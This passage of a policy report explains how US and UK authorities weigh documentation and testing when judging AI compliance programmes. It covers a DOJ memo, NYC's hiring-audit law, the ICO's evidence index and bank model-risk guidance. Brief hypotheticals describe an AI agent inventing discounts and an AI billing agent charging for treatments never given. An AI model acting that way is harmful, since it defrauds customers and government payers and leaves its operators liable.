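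Privacy law can push a company to delete logs that a later criminal investigation might need. Robinson thinks it is worth watching how retention choices made for privacy reasons are treated. A company could write down its reasons when it sets the retention period. That document wouldn't replace the deleted logs, but it would be direct evidence on whether the choice was reasonable, and its date would show that the company didn't invent the reasons after the investigation began.

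The memo creates no new legal duties and does not require companies to keep records in a particular way. A missing log is therefore not an offence under the memo, but without the log the company may be unable to show that its controls worked. An auditor using Zhao's method could call the claim that the controls worked undecidable, but a prosecutor still has to decide whether to bring charges.

### Bad controls and guilty minds

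A poor programme is not in itself a crime. Under the memo, a company isn't criminally liable just because an AI system behaved unexpectedly, but giving a task to an AI system doesn't protect anyone from liability. Prosecutors still have to show that the responsible people had the state of mind that the offence requires. For some offences this includes *wilful blindness*, which roughly means deliberately avoiding the truth.

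Under most statutes, prosecutors can therefore find a company's controls deficient without proving that anybody meant to break the law. Robinson notes a few exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which deals with money laundering. Misconduct also doesn't prove that a programme was ineffective, and prosecutors may give credit for one that devoted suitable attention and resources to AI even though it failed to prevent the offence.

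Some records can make a company's position worse. Suppose an employee warned a manager in March that the overnight AI agent was inventing discounts, and the manager did nothing until September. The warning could help prosecutors show that the manager knew. If the company stopped recording warnings to avoid this risk, that decision could look like wilful blindness, and the company would lose its best chance of fixing faults early.

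A false attestation can lead to a civil case even without a criminal one. In a footnote, the memo refers to the civil actions provision of the False Claims Act, which prohibits false claims for payment from the US government. If a contractor wins federal work by signing a statement that a person checks every output of its AI system, and nobody does, the signed statement could become part of the case against it. The law also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. An employee who knows that the checks don't happen therefore has a financial reason to say so, which gives the government a source of evidence that a customer reading the attestation lacks.

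Officials present all this as encouragement to adopt AI safely. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, asked companies to limit what agents may do, monitor their impact in real time and "welcome independent testing". The memo is only days old, so nobody knows yet how strictly prosecutors will apply it, and the task force may revise it as the technology changes.

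### New York City's missing bias audits

New York City has tried to make enforcement easier by having employers publish the evidence. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. As DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains, an employer must have such a tool independently audited for bias every year, post the audit publicly and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers that break the law can face civil penalties.

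The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. He found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

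The Comptroller's team also repeated some of the department's work. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one. If all 17 were real violations, the department caught one of the 18 known violations, or about 6%.

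The 17 instances were only potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. The result also can't be generalized to every employer in the city unless the 32 companies were chosen at random. But it shows why enforcement records need checking too. Before the Comptroller's audit, the department could have truthfully reported that it had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, and most readers would have concluded that employers were obeying the law.

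The difficulty comes partly from relying on posted documents. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use such software at all. An inspector can't tell which from the website alone and needs other evidence, such as a software vendor's customer list or an interview with the employer's recruiters.

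Complaints don't fill the gap either, because applicants often don't know that software screened them and so have no reason to complain about a missing audit. Employers that break both duties, by neither notifying applicants nor posting anything, are the most likely to escape attention.

This gives employers a reason not to post audits, because an audit showing a large difference between groups supplies the evidence for a complaint or a lawsuit, and an inspector has very little to examine without one. The city could reverse this incentive by looking first for employers that use the software without posting an audit. RiskTemplate describes the Comptroller's 13 recommendations as a push towards more proactive enforcement, and DLA Piper expects pressure on the department to increase.

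### What a UK data protection auditor requests

Examiners who can demand documents are better placed than inspectors who have to search for them on websites. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists what the UK regulator may want to see before it visits an organisation for an AI audit. Most of its roughly ninety entries are administrative records, such as policies, procedures, contracts and logs. They also include job descriptions, minutes of meetings, privacy notices and a mission statement that might show management's support for privacy.

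About ten entries ask for the results of tests or measurements. These matter most for the hypothetical employer:

| Evidence the ICO may request | What the hypothetical employer could send |
|---|---|
| Results of statistical accuracy tests | The share of qualified test applicants that the software rejects |
| Plans for bias tests, and their outcomes | Rejection rates by group, with the test data and model version |
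| Accuracy and bias results supplied during procurement | What the vendor provided before the employer bought the software |
| Change management logs | The date of each model update and each new cut-off score |
| Plans and reports for tests of human review | The number of planted errors that reviewers caught |

The last row is unusually demanding because the employer would have to show that it tested the review itself. An employer that first reads the list when the audit begins could write a testing plan in an afternoon, but it can't produce a year of test results.

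The ICO asks for training programmes, course materials and an analysis of what staff need to learn. It doesn't ask for attendance lists or test scores separately. This makes sense for a first request, because an auditor can judge from the course materials whether the training covered rejected applications. During the visit, the auditor could then ask reviewers what they remember.

The index also has space for the organisation to name the document it supplies for each item. An organisation could therefore fill every row and still have serious problems, since a bias report counts as a document whether its results are good or terrible. Auditors can use the index to find where to start reading, but it doesn't contain the accuracy or bias limits they would need to reach a verdict.

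### How US bank examiners treat models

For decades, banks have used statistical models to decide on loans and measure risk, and their examiners have long experience checking them. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

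The guidance gives documentation a modest role. Good documents help a bank track recommendations and exceptions, and continue its work when staff leave. The guidance focuses mostly on validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected. Reviewers examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

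A policy can't show how a model's predictions compare with later events. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 6% do, the bank has found a fault in the model, however complete the model's file is. But a lender, like the employer, seldom learns whether it was wrong to turn someone away.

The agencies define *effective challenge* as critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A training record can help show expertise, but it can't show whether a junior analyst would tell the head of lending that a profitable model is wrong. The agencies add that validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation chart. An examiner could look for evidence of effective challenge in models that reviewers delayed, restricted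 or sent back.

When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for the bank to understand the model's design and performance, monitor its results and justify any adjustments. The hypothetical employer could take the same approach, since it can test the scoring software without seeing the vendor's code.

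Three limits make SR 26-2 less useful for AI than it first appears. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that departs from it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Examiners can act only if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance also defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so a model that treats some applicants unfairly but makes money isn't its main concern, although other laws may apply. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

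Under this last exclusion, the detailed guidance on checking a conventional statistical model for scoring loans no longer applies if a bank gives the same decision to an AI agent, even though the agent's decision may be harder to check. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls for excluded tools. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the agencies also plan to request information on banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and agents.

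### When a good record reduces a penalty

US prosecutors can reward a company for its compliance programme in several ways, but they don't assess the programme at the same point in time for all of them. The 2024 guidance separates three decisions.

| Decision | Which programme counts | What a policy written after the offence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to bring charges | The one at the time of the offence, and the one at the time of the decision | Help with the later date only |
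| The fine under the US Sentencing Guidelines | The one in place at the time of the misconduct | Nothing for this part of the calculation |
| Whether to impose an outside monitor | The improved one at the time of the settlement | Help, if the company has tested that it would prevent or detect similar misconduct |

Dated records can show which programme existed at a given time. A training record from before the offence supports a claim about that period, unlike one created after investigators arrived. Even for the last decision, prosecutors are to consider whether the company has tested its new controls, so rewriting a policy is only a first step. Forensic Risk Alliance reports that Marnee Rand of the Justice Department told a conference in March 2026 that improvements should begin once the facts emerge and the company understands the root cause, without waiting for settlement talks.

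The largest reward is a *declination*, a decision not to prosecute. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy. AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes three tiers of outcome, with declinations or significantly lower penalties for companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and fix what went wrong. In Compliance Week's *AAG new DOJ policy based on partnership with corporate compliance*, Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, also mentions a robust compliance programme and the absence of aggravating factors, and says a company that meets all of these conditions will get the declination.

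A company with excellent policies therefore still fails the first condition if it hides an offence. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counts five declinations in 2025, under an earlier version of the policy with similar conditions. Since those companies also had to report themselves and cooperate, the number doesn't measure how much their compliance records contributed to the decisions.

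Records help most when they let a company discover its own misconduct. According to Smalley, the December memo treats detection that leads to prompt repairs and self-reporting as strong evidence that a programme was working. Suppose two contractors use the same AI agent to bill a federal health programme, with the same policy and staff training, and in both cases the agent starts charging for treatments that never took place. One contractor compares a sample of bills with patients' files every week. It finds the false charges in the second week, stops the agent, repays the money and reports itself. The other finds out a year later, when investigators call. Both have the same policy and training records, but only the first has a dated record of somebody checking the bills and acting on what they found.
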